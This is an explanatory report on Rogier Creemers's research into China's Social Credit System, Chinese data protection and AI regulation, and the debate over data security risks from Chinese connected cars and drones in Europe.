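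Translation also affects how the system appears to English readers. Creemers's English version refers to a "credit investigation system" covering the entire society, which sounds like a police file on everyone. The underlying term, *zhengxin*, is the ordinary Chinese word for credit reporting and appears in the name of the central bank's Credit Reference Center. Even specialists translate it differently. A 2013 Party decision used the term in a line that Creemers translated as "establish and complete a social credit system", while Minxin Pei, in China Leadership Monitor, has "social credit collection system". Pei also uses "honesty" where Creemers uses "sincerity", a word that makes the state seem to be judging people's feelings when it might only be pursuing fraudsters.

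The outline does aim to raise the "honest mentality" of the whole society, so better wording would not have removed every cause for alarm. But many foreign accounts went further than the outline. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) described a national "trust score" for rating citizens. Creemers had encouraged this reading himself in an earlier interview, quoted in Techdirt's *The Great Database of China*, when he said that people "might need a certain score to get a specific job". His later work, written once he could see what officials had built, is partly a correction of that forecast.

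### Creemers's argument against the single score

*China's Social Credit System* (Creemers, 2018) describes the system as "an ecosystem of initiatives" with a similar logic and rejects the idea that it is a unified machine for social control. Creemers also found the system a fairly crude tool, despite the government's hopes for big data. He posted the paper on SSRN, an online research repository, in May 2018. DigiChina adapted its summary, *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (2018), from his Twitter thread.

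The Social Credit System has its origins in the early 2000s, when China had moved towards a market economy but many people did not pay their debts, ignored court rulings or sold fake goods. Creemers (2020) traces the response in *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, written for the financial research firm Gavekal. The sociologist Lin Junyue proposed pooling data on people and businesses so that the state could reward or punish their conduct. President Jiang Zemin mentioned social credit in a 2002 speech, and the city of Hangzhou began its own scheme the same year with 69 government departments. National guidelines followed in 2007, and in 2011 the Party extended the idea from commerce to social morality. The 2014 outline was largely an attempt to bring order to existing schemes.

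Blacklists are the core of the national system. For example, under rules that the Supreme People's Court first issued in 2013, a court can publish the names of people who refuse to obey its orders to repay a debt. Other bodies then apply their own restrictions, an arrangement known as joint punishment. When Creemers wrote, more than 40 government departments and organisations helped enforce this list, along with some private parties. People on it could not fly or buy certain luxuries, and they faced limits on jobs and loans.

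Most of the central blacklists, of which there were over a dozen, carried narrower penalties, including one for misconduct on trains and planes. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, has explained that agencies also kept "redlists" of people and firms with exemplary records. People were blacklisted for past conduct, without the use of a number or a prediction.

Some local pilots, including Rongcheng's, did rank residents, and someone with a bad ranking could lose a government job or contract. According to *The Global Age of Algorithm*, more than 30 local governments were running pilots at one stage, and they calculated scores in different ways and used them for different purposes. A person's score in one city was therefore a poor guide to their standing elsewhere.

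Much of the confusion comes from Sesame Credit. Buyers and sellers in Alibaba's online shops needed to trust each other, but many had no credit history, so the company's finance arm created its own score. A spokesperson told The Nation that the score drew on purchases, contract compliance, assets, user profiles and money transfers. Users chose to join. A high score brought benefits like those of a loyalty card, and the state did not punish users for a low one. The central bank refused Sesame a licence for credit scoring. Sesame then joined seven other companies and an industry association overseen by the bank to form a new credit-rating firm.

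Creemers concluded that there was no single national score because no part of the system produced one. The blacklists had no numerical scores, the city scores were local, Sesame's score was commercial, and the central bank's credit scores dealt with finance. Foreign reports often combined all four. In 2020 Samantha Power, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, described an AI-driven score based on every citizen's movements, purchases, religion and friends. Creemers called that story largely wrong.

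### Coercion without a score

The social credit system can be harsh even without giving people a score. Cheung and Chen (2021), in *From Datafication to Data State*, argue that it helps create a state that can monitor, evaluate and control its subjects through data. Their argument does not depend on a score. Blacklists impose a serious penalty when they stop a person who has lost a lawsuit from flying, borrowing or taking certain jobs. Creemers accepts part of this criticism, writing that the lists were disproportionate by design because their penalties come on top of the original punishment.

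Creemers's claim that social credit is "not primarily political" is easier to dispute. He reasoned that the Chinese government does not need blacklists to deal with separatism or subversion because it has much more targeted and frightening tools. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2021) offers some support, finding that more invasive security platforms had advanced faster and with far fewer limits. But it also warned of uneven implementation and arbitrary punishment. Local officials can still use a tool designed for debtors against people they dislike, especially if nobody has defined "breaking trust" precisely. Creemers's evidence shows what the central agencies intended and built, but less about how each county used it.

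His finding on technology is also dated. In 2018 he saw no AI or algorithmic decision-making in the social credit system, although some local trials collected information with facial-recognition cameras. Chinese officials have since automated more of their work in other areas. Yu and Creemers (2025) collect case studies of that change in *Automating Governance in China?*, which Leiden University Press published on 18 June 2025. Haiqing Yu is a media scholar at RMIT University in Australia.

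The book treats automated government as a process in which officials learn and adapt while dealing with companies and citizens. Its topics include courts, facial recognition and failures of automated decisions. This approach fits the 2018 argument because it looks for many separate systems instead of one all-seeing computer. The editors still present China as the world's largest techno-authoritarian regime. Haemin Jee's chapter examines social credit as a tool of law enforcement, which is close to Creemers's own view. Other chapters study points systems in Shenzhen and the control of LGBTQ activists, so the collection covers both bureaucratic and repressive uses of sorting people.

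Later policy has mostly followed the course Creemers predicted in 2020. He expected a national Social Credit Law to restrain local governments, limit blacklists to serious offences and make it easier to get off them. He also thought the law would centralise the system, and warned that centralisation, together with the surveillance that spread during the Covid-19 epidemic, would increase the state's capacity for intrusive control.

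In March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines with 23 measures for improving the system. They called for unified national rules, wider sharing of credit information and a clearer procedure for people and firms to repair their records. They did not introduce a national score for individuals, which supports Creemers's best-known point. But their emphasis on unified rules and shared data makes his description of a fragmented ecosystem less accurate than it was in 2018. He had also expected a law, but eleven years after the outline, the guidelines were another policy document.

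## Chinese data and AI law, and the risk from Chinese cars and drones

China's data and security laws, along with narrower rules on particular AI services, impose the binding duties that the 2017 AI plan lacked. Some Europeans fear that Beijing could use the same laws to obtain data from Chinese cars and drones. Creemers and Lee (2025), in *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles*, mention a city councillor in The Hague who wanted a thorough investigation of the espionage risk from BYD vehicles in a municipal transport service for elderly and disabled people. John Lee, a consultant and a researcher at the Leiden Asia Centre, wrote the report with Creemers for the China Knowledge Network.

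### Three data laws with two purposes

Creemers and Lee describe Chinese data policy as an attempt to balance economic growth and security. In 2015 the government called data a "basic strategic resource". Around that time, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance helped persuade officials to tighten digital security, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 contained China's first basic data protection provisions in a national law. In 2020 the State Council ranked data with land, labour and capital as a factor of production, and in 2023 China created a National Data Administration to develop data markets. The two aims often conflict. Strict rules on exporting data, for example, burden both foreign and Chinese businesses.

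China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021 borrows heavily from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including its principles of consent and of collecting no more data than necessary. But the GDPR exists to protect a fundamental right to privacy, while the PIPL mainly protects people against companies, especially large online platforms, and protects them less against the state. A platform may not refuse to serve someone just because they withhold personal information. The law also tries to stop officials from selling government data, without making it hard for public bodies to get the data they need.

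The Data Security Law (DSL), also from 2021, covers data of every kind and aims to prevent harm to national security and the public interest. It divides data into ordinary, important and national core data, and sets stricter duties on security, audits and exports for the higher classes. Creemers and Lee call it a very experimental law. Officials have struggled to assign every type of data to a class, and competing interests have slowed them further. Three years after the law came out, companies were still largely unsure how to comply.

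These two laws have replaced nearly all of the Cybersecurity Law's provisions on data. The older law is still a legal basis for many of the rules on AI and for the duty to report security flaws. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective January 2026, adding a provision that supports AI research and calls for ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks.

### Three sets of AI rules

The first set, in force since 1 March 2022, covers algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate information for users in mainland China, or that assign work to people. It applies to video feeds, search engines and food delivery platforms. DigiChina published Creemers's translation of the final text as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Providers must explain the basic principles of their algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations.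 They may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction, or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Platforms that assign work must protect workers' pay and rest. The rules also control content by requiring providers to promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also conduct a security assessment and, within ten working days of launch, file details of their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large platform, but regulators can also make a service stop updating its information.

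Webster compared this text with the earlier draft. Three other regulators had joined the CAC, and the drafters had added protection for elderly users and a ban on using algorithms to obstruct competitors. They had also removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The second set covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The CAC and the ministries of industry and public security issued it in November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2023). The final text is available in English as AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Under these rules, the provider of an app that puts a person's face into a film scene, for example, must verify the user's identity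 and review both the uploaded material and the result. If the face belongs to someone else, the app must prompt the user to notify that person and get their consent. The provider must also mark the file in a way that does not interfere with its use, and add a visible label if the video might mislead the public. App stores must check that the provider has completed any security assessment and filing.

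Creemers also translated the draft, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The draft required visible labels on all the listed types of content, whether or not they could mislead anyone, and made every provider file with the regulator. The final version requires filing only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, and by the companies that supply their technology. The requirement for suppliers is clearer in the translation in the legal database CYRILLA. The final version also replaces the draft's fixed fines with references to penalties in other laws, but it is stricter in one respect, because it forbids anyone to remove or hide the labels.

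The third set, which the CAC and six other regulators issued on 10 July 2023, covers generative AI. It applies to ChatGPT-like services offered to the public in mainland China, as Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reported. Providers must keep generated content in line with "core socialist values", use lawful sources of training data, and label output as the deep synthesis rules require. Here too, providers of services that can influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and filing.

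Regulators relaxed China's interim measures on generative AI considerably after publishing a draft in April. The British law firm Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*, found the final version more flexible and noted a new section supporting innovation. The Chinese firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out that the drafters had added the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis. The final version also exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

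China has since regulated labelling separately. On 7 March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other regulators issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based partly on the algorithm and deep synthesis rules. Since September 2025 providers have had to add visible labels to content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata.

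### The centre's study of China's AI strategy

*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), which the Leiden Asia Centre published in April 2025, calls this policy "prudent but accommodative", meaning that the government puts economic development first and regulates particular risks as they appear. The changes to the generative AI draft fit that description well. So does the delay of a general AI law, which the State Council planned to submit to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024 before more urgent economic problems took priority.

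Qiao-Franco and van Beek also argue that many actors compete over Chinese AI policy. The CAC prefers stricter control, while the science and industry ministries are generally more lenient. Companies and academics take part through expert committees, draft laws and lobbying. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think practical considerations drive AI policy more than ideology does, and that neither Xi Jinping nor the Party seems to intervene directly in the details, though this is difficult to verify from outside. The rules require providers to follow "mainstream" values and the "correct political direction", so the ministries are probably arguing only about how to regulate within the Party's limits.

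Qiao-Franco and van Beek wrongly write in the study that the deep synthesis rules require providers to take steps against discrimination and against the exploitation of delivery drivers, online consumers and people with gambling addictions. The final text contains no such duties. Articles 8, 20 and 21 of the algorithm rules deal with addiction, workers and consumers, and an explicit duty to prevent gender discrimination came only with the generative AI rules. The mistake does not affect the study's broader argument, but it makes the passage unreliable as a guide to compliance.

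Qiao-Franco and van Beek expect China to turn increasingly towards the Global South. American export controls on advanced chips have made Beijing fear isolation, and Chinese technology companies need new markets. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and China opened an AI cooperation centre for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Qiao-Franco and van Beek doubt that China will dominate its partners, many of which guard their independence and combine Chinese hardware with American software.

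Later events support this forecast only in part. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is consistent with its appeal to countries with little say in existing bodies. But by July 2026 Xi had publicly mentioned "loss of control", which suggests that China is still trying to influence the discussion with richer countries while courting the South. Creemers has also written about the wider region, as a co-author of *Artificial intelligence governance logics with Asian characteristics* (Huang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), a short journal article on governments' priorities.

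### Could Beijing demand Dutch data?

Creemers and Lee examined each law that Chinese authorities might use to get data from a car or drone in the Netherlands. They consider the risk from the PIPL negligible. As they read it, the law protects people in China and applies to foreign companies only when those companies serve or analyse people there, so it gives the authorities no basis for demanding information about a driver in Rotterdam.

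The DSL is less clear, because Article 35 lets law enforcement and national security bodies demand data after a strict approval procedure but does not specify whether this includes data stored abroad. Creemers and Lee rate the current risk as low and advise governments to watch how the law develops. Their uncertainty is about data stored outside China. If a car sends its data to a server in Beijing, the authorities do not have to obtain it from abroad, so it is important to know where the data goes.

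Most of the public debate is about Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work. Creemers and Lee point out several limits. The law penalises people who obstruct the intelligence services but sets no clear penalty for those who fail to help. Cooperation must be "according to law", which suggests that the services cannot force a company to break other Chinese laws. It is unclear whether they could force it to break Dutch law. A company can complain about improper demands, but no independent court can reliably stop the intelligence services.

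Creemers and Lee therefore treat Article 7 as a political question. BYD employs more than 700,000 people, and proof of systematic spying would quickly shut its cars out of rich markets, which Chinese leaders have good reason to avoid. The drone industry is smaller and has less political influence, so it may be less protected. This reasoning applies best to mass surveillance in peacetime. It is much weaker for an operation against one official's car, which would be harder to detect, or for a war in which China had already lost the European market.

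The last legal route is indirect. Since 2021, companies that discover a security flaw in their digital products have had to report it to China's industry ministry within two days, usually before they can fix it. According to an Atlantic Council report that Creemers and Lee cite, the information then reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's spy agency. European companies active in China have the same duty, so avoiding Chinese brands would not remove the problem. Creemers and Lee could not estimate the risk because too little is publicly known about how the system works.

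### What the cars and drones actually send

The evidence on BYD is reassuring but comes largely from the company and its suppliers. In 2024 the head of BYD Europe said that no data would leave Europe and that BYD used Google Cloud and the French company Orange for connectivity. Amazon delivers its software updates. BYD's privacy policy, however, allows data transfers to China if they comply with European law. Its cars have the cybersecurity certificates the EU requires, but a Chinese testing company appears to have handled the certification, probably under a European body such as Germany's TÜV SÜD. Creemers and Lee suggest that regulators should be able to repeat such tests themselves.

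In a project called Lion Cage, independent researchers in Norway examined a single Nio ES8, a Chinese electric SUV. Over seven months they logged more than 200,000 DNS requests, which devices use to look up server addresses. Almost 90% led to China. Most were linked to unencrypted download requests, mainly from the map system checking for new versions. They identified only one request of the type normally used to upload data. The car also kept downloading the same file from a server in Beijing, and the researchers could not establish why.

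The car's main communications chip, from a Swiss supplier, resisted the researchers' hacking attempts. But a small camera monitored the driver's concentration, which Nio described in the manual but not in its marketing. One researcher also told Creemers and Lee that Amazon did not seem to inspect the software updates it delivered, so Chinese security services could insert code without Amazon or the carmaker noticing.

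Creemers and Lee nevertheless concluded from the two cases that American and European cloud companies carry the data to and from these vehicles. This is hard to reconcile with the Nio results. They wrote that some transmissions deserved further explanation, but readers in a hurry may miss that. The two-page summary by the China Knowledge Network's secretariat, *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles* (2025), omits the traffic to China.

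Drones have had more testing. DJI, which has about 70% of the market, lists several audits by American and European organisations, including a laboratory working for the US Department of Homeland Security. The auditors found security flaws, which DJI then fixed, but no unauthorised transmission of data to unexpected parties. A 2018 audit did find that DJI's apps contacted servers in mainland China and Hong Kong, and that flight logs were sent unencrypted when users chose to upload them. An audit covers particular models and software versions, so it gives less assurance after each major update.

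### Should Chinese vehicles have their own rules?

Creemers and Lee think the evidence does not justify a ban or a separate set of rules for Chinese vehicles. They would accept any car that meets the EU's cybersecurity requirements, whatever its origin, and add measures only where testing or an assessment of a particular brand or model raises concerns. They also propose special rules for sensitive places and people, such as switching off certain sensors near military sites and setting requirements for cars that carry senior officials. Regulators could reduce the legal risk for well-meaning hackers who look for flaws.

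Paulina Uznańska of the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw takes a stricter view in *Smartphones on Wheels* (2025). She is particularly worried that China might share data from European roads with Russia. She thinks Beijing could use Article 7 and informal pressure to make carmakers hand over data held abroad, and that it might use connected cars offensively in a crisis or war.

The two reports draw opposite lessons from China's own rules. Chinese regulators want carmakers to process data inside the vehicle where possible, restrict exports of sensitive data and have kept Teslas away from places where leaders were meeting. Creemers and Lee conclude that Chinese manufacturers learn to design secure cars, while Uznańska sees these measures as evidence of how dangerous Beijing thinks a foreign connected car can be. Uznańska's argument is stronger because the Chinese rules do not apply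 in Europe and a manufacturer can configure its cars differently for each market.

Uznańska, citing Bloomberg, writes that the car in the Nio test sent about 90% of its outgoing communications to China, including voice commands and location data. Creemers and Lee's more careful and detailed account shows that this figure counts requests, most of them apparently routine, so it does not mean that 90% of the driver's data went to China. The researchers did not decrypt all the traffic, so the test does not show how much personal data was sent there. The car, an ES8, is also a 2018 model, older than China's main rules on car data, and may not be representative of newer cars.

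In practice, both sides want better testing, protection for sensitive sites and higher standards for all manufacturers. But Uznańska does not think the current EU approval system is enough and wants an additional security certificate, modelled partly on the tests China introduced in 2024. Uznańska also calls such rules a potential "non-tariff barrier" and hopes they would help European software and sensor companies. That aim would make it easier for China to dismiss the rules as protectionism and retaliate, a risk that Creemers and Lee also raise.

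The question has become more urgent as sales have grown. Chinese carmakers sold about 810,000 vehicles in Europe in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. The United States is phasing in a ban on Chinese software and communications hardware in new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. In September 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency warned about products that send data to China, including connected cars. By January 2026 Poland was preparing to keep Chinese cars out of protected military sites.

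The EU had not gone that far when Uznańska's report came out. Its Data Act restricts foreign governments' access to data where this would conflict with European law, and the European Commission was assessing the cybersecurity risks of connected cars, but the EU had no comprehensive framework or detailed system of mandatory audits. Uznańska does not list the Netherlands among the countries taking national measures. A Dutch municipality choosing cars for its transport service would have had to rely mainly on EU vehicle approval, privacy law and its own checks.
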